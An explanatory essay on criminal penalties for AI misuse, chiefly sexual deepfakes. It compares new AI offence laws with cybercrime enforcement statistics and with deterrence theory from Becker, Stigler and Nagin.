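# What cybercrime prosecution records predict about criminal penalties for AI misuse

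## The question, the laws and how a case moves through the system

Since about 2018, legislatures in many countries have made certain harmful uses of artificial intelligence crimes. Most of these laws target deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or voice recordings of real people made or altered with AI. *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026) counted 89 such laws in 41 US states between January 2018 and May 2025, covering child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, elections, and newer uses such as impersonation for fraud. AI misuse, meaning a person's use of an AI system to harm others, is a wider category that also includes using AI to defraud victims and break into computers.

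The AI laws are too new to show by themselves whether criminal penalties reduce AI misuse. The first conviction under the main US federal statute came only in April 2026 (Offenhartz, 2026, *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*). Cybercrime offers a much longer record, because police and courts have been enforcing computer-crime laws for some three decades. *Cybercrime Laws*, a study for the International Press Institute (Brouillette, Wiseman and Simiyu, 2025), puts the number of countries with such a law above 150.

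Cybercrime is a natural comparison for AI misuse because the acts are similar. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it goes offline, can take less skill and money to launch than to trace. Deepfakes are also cheap to make. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) describes a 15-year-old in South Korea who produced 590 pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and ran three channels on the messaging service Telegram. In both fields, offenders need never meet their victims and can hide behind accounts, so detectives have to identify a person from a username. The evidence may also be on a server in another country.

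Ransomware gangs rarely know their victims, but people who make sexual deepfakes often do. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study of how Gyeonggi Province responds to these crimes, describes one of the best-known Korean cases, in which two graduates of Seoul National University made about 2,000 deepfakes of 61 women, twelve of them from their own university. A victim who can name a likely suspect gives police a lead they seldom have in a hacking case. The cybercrime record is therefore probably a better guide to deepfakes made by strangers than to those made by classmates.

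### Two kinds of cybercrime

Lawyers divide cybercrime into two kinds. Cyber-dependent crimes, such as hacking, spreading malware and denial-of-service attacks, can only be committed with a computer. Cyber-enabled crimes are older crimes that people now commit through computers, such as fraud, forgery, harassment and, in some countries, libel. The distinction matters because a court in a hacking trial decides whether the defendant entered a system without permission, while a court in a harassment or libel trial must judge somebody's words. A cybercrime law that covers harassment or libel therefore also applies to speech.

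In Nigeria, according to Brouillette and colleagues, the authorities have repeatedly used the "cyberstalking" article of a 2015 cybercrime act against journalists and social media users who criticised officials. Lawmakers also tend to attach heavier penalties to the online version of an old offence, as Tunisia did in its Decree-Law 54. Brouillette and colleagues chose their 30 countries because the use of these laws against journalists was growing there, so their review is good evidence of how loose wording leads to prosecutions but not of how common this is among the 150.

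Someone who uses AI to break into a network commits a cyber-dependent crime, and ordinary hacking laws already apply. The new AI statutes mostly cover making, sharing or viewing content, which are cyber-enabled crimes. Covering content does not by itself make them censorship laws, since a law against fake nudes of real women is far narrower than one against offences against "public order". Much depends on the drafting, which differs by country.

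### The AI offences on the books

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish online a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. A digital forgery is an intimate image made or altered with AI or other software that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent and had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in public or commercially, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either meant harm or caused it. If the victim is a minor, they must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such an image in order to coerce or distress someone, but it does not criminalize making or keeping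 one.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, describes these as new criminal prohibitions, which they were at the federal level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics called the wording too broad and warned of censorship. The criminal clauses seem fairly well limited to prevent that. The concern applies more strongly to the other half of the act, which requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith.

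Sharing fake intimate images of adults without their consent was already a crime in England and Wales. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 6 February 2026, also makes it an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors must prove that the accused acted intentionally and did not reasonably believe that the victim consented, but not that anyone shared the image or that the accused wished the victim harm. A request is a crime even if nobody fulfils it, wherever in the world the recipient is. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, a defence that ministers must review within two years. The law firm DLA Piper, in *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026), called enforcement against anonymous users "the real test".

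South Korea has gone furthest. In 2020 it made it a crime to make or distribute sexual deepfakes against the subject's will, as Oh reported at the time in *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment*. Prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the material. An amendment of October 2024 removed that requirement, raised the maximum penalty and made it a crime to possess or view such material. The National Assembly passed it by 241 votes to none, after deleting the word "knowingly" from the possession clause. The Asia Business Daily, in *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*, concluded that courts could now punish viewers who did not know that a video was a deepfake. But Korea's Criminal Act ordinarily excuses people who are unaware of the facts that make their conduct a crime, and a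 court may well apply that rule here.

Even this law has a gap. A court in Goyang acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-made nudes because the evidence did not prove that the women in them were real. A bill to close this gap was before a parliamentary subcommittee in August 2026 (Jung, 2026, *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*).

Australia's federal offence dates from September 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* makes it a crime to send sexual material of an adult over a phone or internet service while knowing that the adult does not consent, or being reckless about whether they do. Giving no thought to consent counts as recklessness. The offence covers both genuine and AI-made material. The act replaced an older section on private sexual material, so it mostly revises an existing crime,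 with a heavier penalty if the sender also made or altered the material.

South Korea's election law also bans some AI-made content. In the 90 days before a vote, Article 82-8 prohibits making, editing, distributing, screening or posting campaign material that uses AI-made sound, images or video that people can hardly tell from the real thing. Before the June 2025 presidential election, *6·3 제21대 대통령선거* (2025), in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, reported a warning from the National Election Commission that the ban covers posts praising a candidate as well as posts attacking one. Prosecutors do not have to show that the content deceived or harmed anybody. Of all these offences, this one restricts political speech the most, and its maximum prison term equals the Korean maximum for making a sexual deepfake.

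| Law | Conduct | Penalty | New or old crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Take It Down Act | Publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult | Up to 2 years | New federal crime |
| | The same, of a minor | Up to 3 years | New federal crime |
| | Threatening to publish one | Up to 18 months (adult) or 30 months (minor) | New federal crime |
| England and Wales, section 138 | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | Up to 6 months (51 weeks after a pending change in sentencing law) | New |
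| South Korea, Article 14-2 | Making or sharing a sexual deepfake | Up to 7 years, or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $36,000) | Old; the maximum was 5 years |
| | Sharing online for profit | At least 3 years | Old; the maximum was 7 years |
| | Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | Up to 3 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won | New |
| Australia, federal Criminal Code | Sending sexual material without consent | Up to 6 years; 7 if the sender made or altered it | Replaces an older offence |
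| South Korea, election law | Realistic AI-made campaign material in the last 90 days | Up to 7 years, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won | New |

The maximum sentence for making one fake nude of an adult and showing it to nobody is seven years in South Korea and six months in England. The federal laws of the United States and Australia set no penalty for it.

### From offence to sentence

Suppose someone turns a holiday photo of a student called Ana into a nude and posts it in a private chat group. The crime is complete, but if no one in the group tells Ana, nobody will investigate it.

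If a friend does tell her, Ana has to decide whether to go to the police. Many victims don't, out of shame or because they expect nothing to come of it. Korean police must as a rule notify a minor's parents about an investigation, and Kim writes in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* that some minors give up on reporting when they learn this. If Ana does report, an officer must decide whether the conduct is a crime. An obvious cartoon, for instance, would fall outside the American definition.

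The next step is attribution, which means proving that a particular person was behind the account. Detectives ask the platform for subscriber details, perhaps through a foreign government, but the data may no longer exist. Many cases stop at this point. Korean police suspended 38% of the deepfake cases they decided in 2023, mostly because they could not reach the suspect, compared with 11% of all digital sex crime cases. Even a good lead may identify only a household's internet connection. Investigators then have to seize and examine the phones in the house, which can delay the case if the laboratory has a long queue. In England, prosecutors must bring the charge within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence.

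The file then goes to a prosecutor, who may find the evidence too weak or, if the suspect is sixteen, may prefer to give a warning rather than go to trial. If the prosecutor files charges, the suspect pleads guilty or stands trial, and a conviction may bring probation instead of prison.

Criminologists call this loss of cases along the way attrition. Its arithmetic explains how two figures that sound contradictory can both be right. Take some invented numbers:

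- 9,000 people make a sexual deepfake.
- Victims report 1,800 of them.
- Police record 1,500 of the reports as crimes.
- Police identify a suspect in 300 of those, a clearance rate of 20%.
- Prosecutors charge 100 people.
- Courts convict and punish 90.

The conviction rate, the share of prosecuted defendants whom courts find guilty, is 90%, but an offender's chance of being punished is 90 in 9,000, or 1%. The conviction rate covers only the last step, and it tends to be high when prosecutors bring only their strongest cases, which is sensible when investigators are scarce. Enforcement can therefore be weak even when the conviction rate is high. In this example, convicting every defendant would raise an offender's risk from 1% to 1.1%, while doubling the share of victims who report would raise it to 2%, if police and prosecutors kept up with the extra cases.

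A longer maximum sentence can change these numbers only indirectly, because investigators' powers often depend on it. Extradition treaties, for example, commonly apply only to offences that carry at least a year in prison, and the English offence carries less.

### Two hypotheses

Under the deterrence hypothesis, criminal penalties reduce AI misuse because would-be offenders learn that the act is a serious crime and fear the consequences. Han Duck-soo, then South Korea's prime minister, argued along these lines when the cabinet approved the 2024 amendment. He said many offenders were teenagers who did not realise how serious the crime was, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*.

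A government survey of 2,145 Korean pupils, taken a few weeks after the amendment, only partly supports this. 백 and 박 report that 89% of the pupils called sexual deepfakes a crime that deserves punishment, so ignorance was not universal, although some pupils may have learned this from the publicity that autumn. Asked why such incidents happen, 44% said that offenders expect not to get caught and 38% said that the punishment is weak. These are classmates' guesses about offenders, but they suggest that a heavier sentence addresses only part of the problem.

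The discretion hypothesis holds that penalties have little effect on the amount of harm and mainly give the authorities a wider choice of whom to prosecute. Where forensic capacity is thin (few trained investigators, slow laboratories, no quick channel to foreign platforms), police cannot find anonymous offenders, but they can always find people who publish under their real names, such as a journalist or opposition activist who posts AI-made satire. If the law is broad enough to cover both, police will pursue the satirist and not the harmful offender, and this can happen without anyone planning it. Officials who do want to silence someone can use the same law.

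If penalties deter, offending should fall after a new law or a wave of arrests, compared with similar conduct or places that the change did not affect. It should fall most where the risk of being caught rose most, and it should not simply move to another service. Defendants should roughly resemble offenders as a whole, with the worst offenders overrepresented. If penalties mainly widen officials' discretion, offending should continue much as before, while prosecutions fall on people who are easy to identify or inconvenient to officials. Such cases should cluster around elections and protests, and a fair number should collapse after the arrest has harmed the defendant. Both could be true in one country, where the same law might deter schoolboys and let a minister pursue a grudge.

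Korean police recorded 168 deepfake sex crimes in 2023 and 550 in 2024. In 2024 a scandal at several universities prompted victims to come forward, police began a crackdown, and the legislature widened the offence. The rise may reflect more deepfakes, more reporting or more policing, so police figures alone cannot show whether offending increased. Counts that do not depend on the police are better evidence. Network sensors provide such counts for denial-of-service attacks, because they log attacks whether or not anyone complains. For sexual deepfakes, the nearest equivalents are victim surveys and the caseloads of support centres, though caseloads also grow when victims find out that the centres exist.

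## What deterrence theory predicts when most offenders are not caught

The deterrence hypothesis rests on an old idea, that people weigh the likely punishment before they break the law. The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria wrote about it in the eighteenth century, and in 1968 the economist Gary Becker turned it into a mathematical model. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than out of anything else they could do with their time and resources. On this view criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as:

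EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain, including any pleasure, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much the person values a given sum. For people who neither like nor dislike risk, U is the sum itself, and the formula becomes Y − p × f. If they would gain nothing by not offending, they offend whenever Y exceeds p × f, the expected penalty.

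In the invented example of 9,000 people who make sexual deepfakes, courts punish 90, so the probability of punishment, p, is 1%. Even if all 90 served the English maximum of six months, the expected penalty would be less than two days in prison per offender. With the South Korean maximum of seven years, it would be about 26 days. A country could also reach 26 days with six-month sentences by punishing 14% of offenders.

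The model treats those two policies as equivalent because only the product of p and f enters the decision, but their costs differ. Raising p takes more police officers, judges and juries. Raising f and lowering p in proportion saves that money and keeps total prison time the same, since fewer people serve longer terms. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very harshly. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe sentences with a low chance of capture. Legislators who face anonymous online offenders are tempted to do the same, because they can raise a maximum sentence with one vote, while a digital forensics laboratory takes years to build.

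The model also explains why cheap AI tools strain enforcement even if the law and the police stay the same. An easier offence attracts more people. If 27,000 people made deepfakes and courts still punished 90, p would fall from 1% to a third of 1%, making the offence more attractive still. Making the act harder also discourages offending. George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted 1974) gives the example of banknotes, where a more complicated design raises the cost of counterfeiting. A company can similarly discourage offending without any prosecution by stopping its image generator from undressing real people.

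### Certainty and severity

Becker knew that judges thought the certainty of punishment deterred crime more than its severity, and early statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States supported that view. His model was consistent with it only if offenders liked risk. An offender who likes risk may be deterred by a 10% chance of one year in prison but not by a 1% chance of ten years, although the expected penalty is the same.

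Later research supports the judges but suggests other reasons. *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin's restatement of his 2013 review, relies mainly on five studies of the threat of prison. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third, and police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people with only one such conviction. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect. Two studies found no convincing drop in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts take over.

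The remaining study was a randomized trial on people who had not paid court fines. The imminent threat of even a short jail term made many of them pay. Nagin concluded that short sentences deter, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little, if any, deterrence. If that holds for deepfakes, England's move from no offence to a six-month maximum should deter more than South Korea's increase from five years to seven.

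Nagin also refined the old claim about certainty. Nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught, rather than the later steps between an offence and a sentence. It therefore supports efforts to identify more suspects, but provides very little information about whether a higher conviction rate deters anyone. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US Justice Department research agency's summary of Nagin's 2013 essay, states that there is no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction becomes more likely. This is a gap in the research and doesn't prove that conviction is irrelevant, since arrests would presumably stop frightening people if they never led to any penalty.

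Harsher penalties have a weak effect partly because people respond only to the risks they perceive, and NIJ notes that criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. Tyler (2024), summarizing research on perceived risk, ranked the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. A 15-year-old with a "nudify" app probably doesn't know the legal penalty, but may well have heard that the police came to somebody's house.

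Delay matters too. Marvell and Moody (2001) pointed out that the additional years under a three-strikes law begin only after the prison term a repeat offender would have served anyway. Suppose an offender gives each successive year in prison 80% of the weight of the year before, a figure invented for illustration. Five years then weigh as much as 3.36 immediate years and seven years as much as 3.95, so a 40% longer sentence adds only about 18% to the threat. Nagin is less sure than Tyler that speed helps. People who expect to go to prison may prefer to get it over with, in which case a prompt punishment is no worse for them than a delayed one.

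Nagin argues that the certainty of being caught is a strong deterrent because arrest has consequences outside the courtroom. Family and friends find out, and the offender may lose a job or a place at school. These consequences depend on whether the offender is arrested and hardly at all on the maximum sentence. They should deter a student who makes nudes of classmates much more than an extortionist whose associates do the same work.

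How much of this applies to online crime is unclear, because the best evidence comes from police officers on the street. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Nagin thinks the police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops crimes before they happen, and a private chat group has no obvious equivalent. He also thinks that better investigation after the fact, the usual remedy for cybercrime, probably does little to raise the risk of arrest. But the studies behind that judgment were about ordinary detective work, and a police force that has never had a digital laboratory may have more room to improve.

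Prolific offenders are a partial exception to the low odds of detection. Stigler noted that if each offence carries a chance p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per offence, someone who commits 100 offences has a 63% chance of being detected at least once. This assumes that the chances are independent, which may not be true online, where a careless user leaves the same phone number everywhere and a careful one hides all 100 offences behind the same disguise. Some offenders also respond to enforcement by becoming harder to catch instead of stopping, which criminologists study as part of "restrictive deterrence" (*Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*). Hiding is easier for a hacker than for a street dealer, so a campaign of arrests may reduce offending but also lower p for those who continue.

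### When the penalty is the same for small and large crimes

Heavy penalties may do harm even if severity deters only weakly. Stigler pointed out that if the law cuts off a thief's hand for stealing $5, the thief may as well steal $5,000. He called the incentive to stop at the smaller crime marginal deterrence, and it exists only if the expected penalty rises with the size of the crime. Under Becker's formula, if the expected penalty is flat, the offender always does better by choosing the offence with the larger gain.

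In an invented example, an attacker gains 100 by knocking a shop's website offline or 300 by knocking a hospital's offline. If the expected penalty is 20 for the shop and 250 for the hospital, the shop is the better target, with a net gain of 80 against 50. Suppose the legislature then raises the expected penalty for every attack to 250. Attacking the shop now brings a net loss of 150, while attacking the hospital still brings a net gain of 50. Attackers who can only manage the shop give up and the others switch to the hospital, so there are fewer attacks, but the remaining ones are worse. *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2013) attributes to this mechanism an increase in the intensity of denial-of-service attacks where countries enforced the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime.

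Under some of the new AI offences, the maximum penalty rises little or not at all when an offender goes on to share an image. South Korea has the same maximum for making a sexual deepfake as for sharing it. In the United States, a blackmailer who threatens to publish a fake nude of an adult, and who thinks the police already know his name, risks only six more months by carrying out the threat. The problem is smaller than it looks from the statutes, because judges can sentence well below the maximum. Posting an image also makes it much more likely that someone will report it, so publication raises the expected penalty even where the maximum stays the same. A legislature that wants to discourage sharing would still do better to set a much higher maximum for sharing an image than for making it or threatening to share it.

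### Why the easy cases win

Becker and Stigler mostly asked how a government should enforce its laws. In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001), William Stuntz argued that one cannot tell from the criminal code who actually ends up in court. He held that the definition of crimes matters mainly because it gives power to prosecutors, "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers". His argument, which has been very influential among criminal lawyers, concerned the politics that keep American criminal law growing. According to a later review, *De-Democratizing Criminal Law* (2020), he traced that growth to elections.

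Legislators gain votes by creating offences and seldom lose any, as the unanimous Korean vote of 2024 illustrates. They also remove elements that are hard to prove, such as the intention to distribute a deepfake. Each change may be sensible, but together they produce more potential defendants than any court could handle. Somebody then has to choose which ones to prosecute, and that choice determines what the law means in practice.

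Stuntz was writing about the United States, where prosecutors have wide discretion. Rules requiring them to charge whenever they have enough evidence would limit that discretion, but would not help police find an anonymous suspect. For digital crime, finding the suspect probably matters more than the decision to charge. A signed article needs hardly any work on attribution, and the only real dispute is whether its words break the law, while an anonymous break-in may need a great deal of that work and still yield no suspect. The difference in difficulty between the two kinds of case grows as forensic capacity falls.

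Stigler complained that enforcement agencies often look for "numerous, easy cases" to improve their records. His example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which reported that it had inspected 12,625 plants for honest labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. Those numbers measure the agency's activity but not how much harm it prevented.

The table illustrates how strong this incentive could be, using only invented figures. The last column assumes a cybercrime unit of ten investigators who spend all of their combined 2,000 working days a year on one kind of case.

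| Type of case | Investigator-days per case | Chance of conviction | Convictions per day | Convictions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous intrusion | 200 | 10% | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Anonymous intrusion, after training | 100 | 20% | 0.002 | 4 |
| Fake nude by a classmate whom the victim can name | 15 | 50% | 0.033 | 67 |
| Signed post that breaks a broad speech offence | 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 240 |

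A day spent on signed posts yields 240 times as many convictions as a day spent on intrusions. Training that halved the time spent on an intrusion case and doubled the success rate would achieve far more than most training does, but it would still leave a 60-fold gap. Even if every intrusion case ended in conviction, the unit would have to finish each one in just over eight days to match the posts. The same training may also speed up the easy cases. If officers learn to copy social media evidence in half the time, a post takes two and a half days and the gap is 120-fold.

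If agencies pursue convictions, narrowing the law will change which cases they prefer, but training alone will not. If the legislature repeals the offence that covers the signed post, the most rewarding case left in the table is the classmate's fake nude, which has a real victim. The police will still have an incentive to take easy cases, but they will be pursuing somebody who did harm. The anonymous intruder will still rank last, and a police chief who wants to catch hackers will have to reserve days for them. The two reforms therefore work best together.

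### How far the argument holds

The table exaggerates in one respect, because easy cases can run out. If the unit receives only 50 complaints a year about signed posts, those take 250 days and leave 1,750 for everything else. How much a broad offence distorts policing therefore depends on how many people commit it in public, and an offence such as "false news" or "insulting an official" could cover a large part of any social network.

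A more serious weakness is the assumption that agencies count convictions. Police also respond to the seriousness of a crime, to victims and to newspapers. Stigler himself expected the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, and cited the British hunt for the Great Train Robbers. If the unit weighs each conviction by the harm behind it, it will prefer the intrusion when the intrusion did at least 240 times as much harm as the post, or 60 times as much after training. A ransomware attack on a hospital passes either test when compared with an insulting post about a minister. For a unit like this, training does change which cases come first, especially among crimes of middling harm. Whether training improves the choice of cases depends on how governments judge their police, and a donor could reasonably ask about that before paying for a course.

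The argument also does not explain every prosecution of a journalist. A government that wants to silence a reporter would spend 500 working days on the case even if the ratio of convictions to working days is poor. It may not even need a conviction, since the arrest, the seized laptop and the legal bills punish the reporter anyway. Becker noted in a footnote that his model could include the cost of arrests and trials that end without a conviction. Stigler thought the state should in principle reimburse people who are charged and then acquitted, because otherwise the enforcement agency ignores the costs it imposes on them.

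Changes in the law can help distinguish the two explanations. If police prosecute writers because such cases take little work, repealing the speech offence should end most of these prosecutions. If officials want revenge, the same people should soon face other charges, such as tax evasion or disturbing the peace. Repeal would still help in that case, because it removes the most convenient charge.

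Prosecuting harmless people weakens deterrence. Stigler pointed out that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because deterrence depends on the difference between what happens to people if they offend and what happens if they don't. The same logic applies when police arrest someone whose only offence is a critical article, and such arrests do nothing to make hacking look riskier if hackers go free.

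Supporters of the new AI offences can fairly reply to much of this that most people never estimate p × f. They refrain from a crime because they think it wrong or would be ashamed to be known for it, and a criminal law can strengthen both feelings even without arrests. Becker's model allows for this by including "law-abidingness", which education might increase, among the influences on offending. People also have to know about the threat. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* quotes the legal scholars Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins, who described the threat of punishment as "a form of advertising". Han Duck-soo was making this kind of argument when he said that teenagers did not understand how serious deepfakes were. If he was right, offending among pupils should have fallen soon after the publicity, before many arrests, and the maximum sentence should have mattered little.

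Shame deters some offenders more than others. Pupils have parents and classmates whose opinion matters to them, whereas a stranger who sells deepfakes on Telegram deals with customers who are unlikely to disapprove. Shame also depends partly on detection, because people cannot condemn an offender they have not identified. It depends on public respect for the law as well. If most of the convictions that people read about are of reporters, a conviction for making a fake nude will probably carry less shame.

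## How often reported cybercrime ends in conviction

The deterrence hypothesis depends on p, the chance that courts punish an offender, and official records allow a rough estimate of it for hacking. In 2018 prosecutors in England and Wales took 51 people to court under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main hacking law, and courts convicted 45 (88%), according to The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?*. Victims reported about 17,900 hacking incidents that year (MoneyAge, *Less than 1% of cyber crimes prosecuted*), so there was about one conviction for every 400 reports.

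The share of reports that end in conviction is the closer guide to p, but it is only a rough one. Reports and convictions come from different agencies, which count different things.

### What the official counts measure

Official figures can show the same hacking spree as 300, 30, 3 or 1, depending on what they count. Suppose a man breaks into 300 email accounts and 30 of the victims report it. The police record 30 offences. Prosecutors may charge him with three of them, and the court tables will show one defendant, listed under his most serious offence.

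The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that there were 817,000 computer misuse incidents (hacking and malware) in England and Wales in the year to June 2026. The estimate comes from a survey of people aged 16 and over about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. The national reporting centre recorded 62,241 computer misuse offences in the same period, or about one for every 13 incidents in the survey estimate. The survey excludes crimes against companies and public bodies, such as a ransomware attack on a hospital.

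At the prosecution stage, the Crown Prosecution Service counts defendants, and counts the same person again for each separate set of proceedings. The Attorney General's Office has published a count of offences instead. Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces a written answer in which the Solicitor General, Ellie Reeves, told Parliament that 992 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing between April 2020 and March 2025. The yearly totals ranged from 179 to 232, with no clear trend. The number of people is smaller than the number of offences, and the prosecution service holds no data on how the cases ended. Dividing 992 by the number of reports therefore gives neither a prosecution rate nor a conviction rate.

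Timing and changes of charge can also distort the conviction rate for a single year. A table in Hansard's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* shows 7 prosecutions under the act in 1992 but 10 convictions, because some defendants had first appeared in court a year earlier or had originally faced a different charge. Open Rights Group's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* lists a "conviction ratio" of 180% for 2010, when 10 people went to court and 18 were found guilty. Combining years removes most of the distortion. The Open Rights Group table shows 355 prosecutions and 252 convictions from 2003 to 2015, a rate of 71%. The 88% rate in 2018 was well above that, perhaps by chance, since with only 51 defendants five verdicts change the rate by about ten points.

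Journalists also sometimes confuse prosecutions with convictions. The law firm RPC counted 65 prosecutions for hacking in 2018, and MoneyAge reported them as prosecutions. A year later IT Pro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* called the same 65 "successful prosecutions" and described a fall to 57 as a drop in convictions. It is unclear why RPC's count differs from the other 2018 count of 51, although the two may cover different twelve-month periods.

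Local figures can be even more misleading. In response to a freedom of information request, Greater Manchester Police (2025) found nine Computer Misuse Act offences recorded since 2019. But the national centre sent the force 111 such offences to investigate in the year to March 2025 alone. The force had searched its own system for three offence codes, and most hacking reports go to the national centre, so its count probably missed nearly all of them.

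No count of convictions exists for cybercrime as a whole. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2021), a minister said that the court database does not separate online offences from others. It also does not identify ransomware, malware or phishing, because the law does not define them as distinct crimes. Finding these cases would mean searching court files by hand. The same problem will affect records of AI misuse. Courts can count cases under England's new offence of creating a fake intimate image because it is a separate crime. But a fraudster who clones a voice with AI commits ordinary fraud, and the court data will not distinguish that case from one involving a forged cheque.

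### From report to charge in England and Wales

The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* is the fullest recent source. Victims reported hacking and fraud to a national centre, then called Action Fraud. A bureau at the City of London Police decided which reports to send to local forces. The table compares recorded offences with ONS survey estimates. The survey estimate for computer misuse covers the year to June 2025, and the other figures cover the year to March 2025.

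| Stage, year to March 2025 | Computer misuse | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the crime survey | 663,000 | 4.2 million |
| Recorded offences | 55,576 | 1,225,778 |
| Offences sent to a police force | 2,202 | 50,715 |
| Offences that ended in a charge | 61 | 5,530 |
| Charges as a share of recorded offences | 0.11% | 0.45% |
| Charges as a share of survey incidents | 0.009% | 0.13% |

That year, the police charged someone in 6.3% of other recorded crimes with a victim, such as theft and assault, which is 57 times the rate for computer misuse. The two rates are not perfectly comparable, because the Home Office can follow an individual burglary to its outcome, but for hacking it can only compare one year's charges with one year's reports. No plausible correction for this difference would close the gap.

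Most reports that drop out do so before a detective sees them, because the bureau sends on only those with a viable lead. Many others drop out later. Police forces closed 4,667 computer misuse cases in the year and identified no suspect in 3,190 of them. They identified a suspect in a little over 1,000 and brought charges in 61 of those, or about 6%. The most common reason for dropping cases with a suspect was a lack of evidence, even though the victim supported the prosecution.

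*The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime* (Scholes, 2018) tracked 115,991 reports that victims made between April and September 2013. A computer scored each report for useful leads, such as a suspect's bank account or phone number, and staff reviewed about 44% of the reports. They sent 41% of those to a police force or another agency, and 16% of the cases sent out produced a recorded outcome. Multiplying the three shares gives 2.9%, or about 3,300 cases. Scholes estimates the share at around 2%, by comparing all outcomes in those six months with all reports. Outcomes also include cautions and deaths of offenders, so the share that led to a conviction was lower. However, many forces were not yet returning their results regularly, so the records understate the number of outcomes.

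Missing returns also affect the recent figures. Charges for computer misuse fell from 147 to 61 in a year, but the Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its data, and the Home Office expects the totals to rise. The Solicitor General's count for the same twelve months is 197 offences at a first hearing, more than three times the 61. Some of those will be several charges against one person. Others probably never passed through the national centre, for instance because an employer went straight to the police, or another agency led the investigation and did not have to report the result. Even if the true number of charges were 197, they would be only 0.35% of recorded offences.

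The number of frauds sent to police forces doubled in a year, but the doubling is a misleading measure of effort. Nearly 90% of the increase went to the Metropolitan Police and included one very large case. Referrals to other forces rose by 14%.

Newer figures will take a while to appear. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud and computer misuse because the City of London Police moved to a new reporting system, Report Fraud, in December 2025. The charge rate for other crimes with a victim rose to 7.3% that year, but nobody can yet tell whether the rate for cybercrime also rose.

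### The charity's estimate

The Cyber Helpline, a charity that supports victims, published much-quoted alternative figures in *The UK Justice System is Failing Cybercrime Victims* (2024), using its own data and official statistics. It found that 36% of cybercrime victims report to the police, 87% of cases close immediately without further investigation, and 98% of cyber-enabled crimes end in no further action. It also found that cybercrime victims are seven times less likely than victims of offline crime to see anyone charged.

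The 36% is much higher than the ONS figures, in which fewer than one in ten computer misuse incidents reach the reporting centre, mostly because the charity counts a wider range of offences. Its five million victims a year include people who suffered stalking, harassment and intimate image abuse, and someone whose former partner is threatening her has more reason to call the police than someone whose email account sent out spam. The wider range also explains why "seven times" is so much smaller than the 57 for computer misuse alone.

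The charge rates for each type of offence matter more for AI misuse than the totals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds*, about one in 1,000 computer misuse and fraud cases leads to a charge, compared with 12 in 1,000 intimate abuse offences, the category closest to sexual deepfakes. The higher rate fits the idea that victims of intimate abuse can often name a suspect, but it is still so low that knowing the offender helps far less than one might expect.

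### Whom the courts convict, and what sentence they receive

Once a case reaches court, hacking defendants are convicted at about the same rate as other defendants. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) reported a conviction rate of 81.6% for all crimes between October and December 2025, based on completed prosecutions in its own files. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice System Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows 1.36 million defendants and 1.20 million convicted offenders in the year to March 2026. The ministry advises against calculating a conviction rate from these two figures, for the same reason that the hacking table produced 180%.

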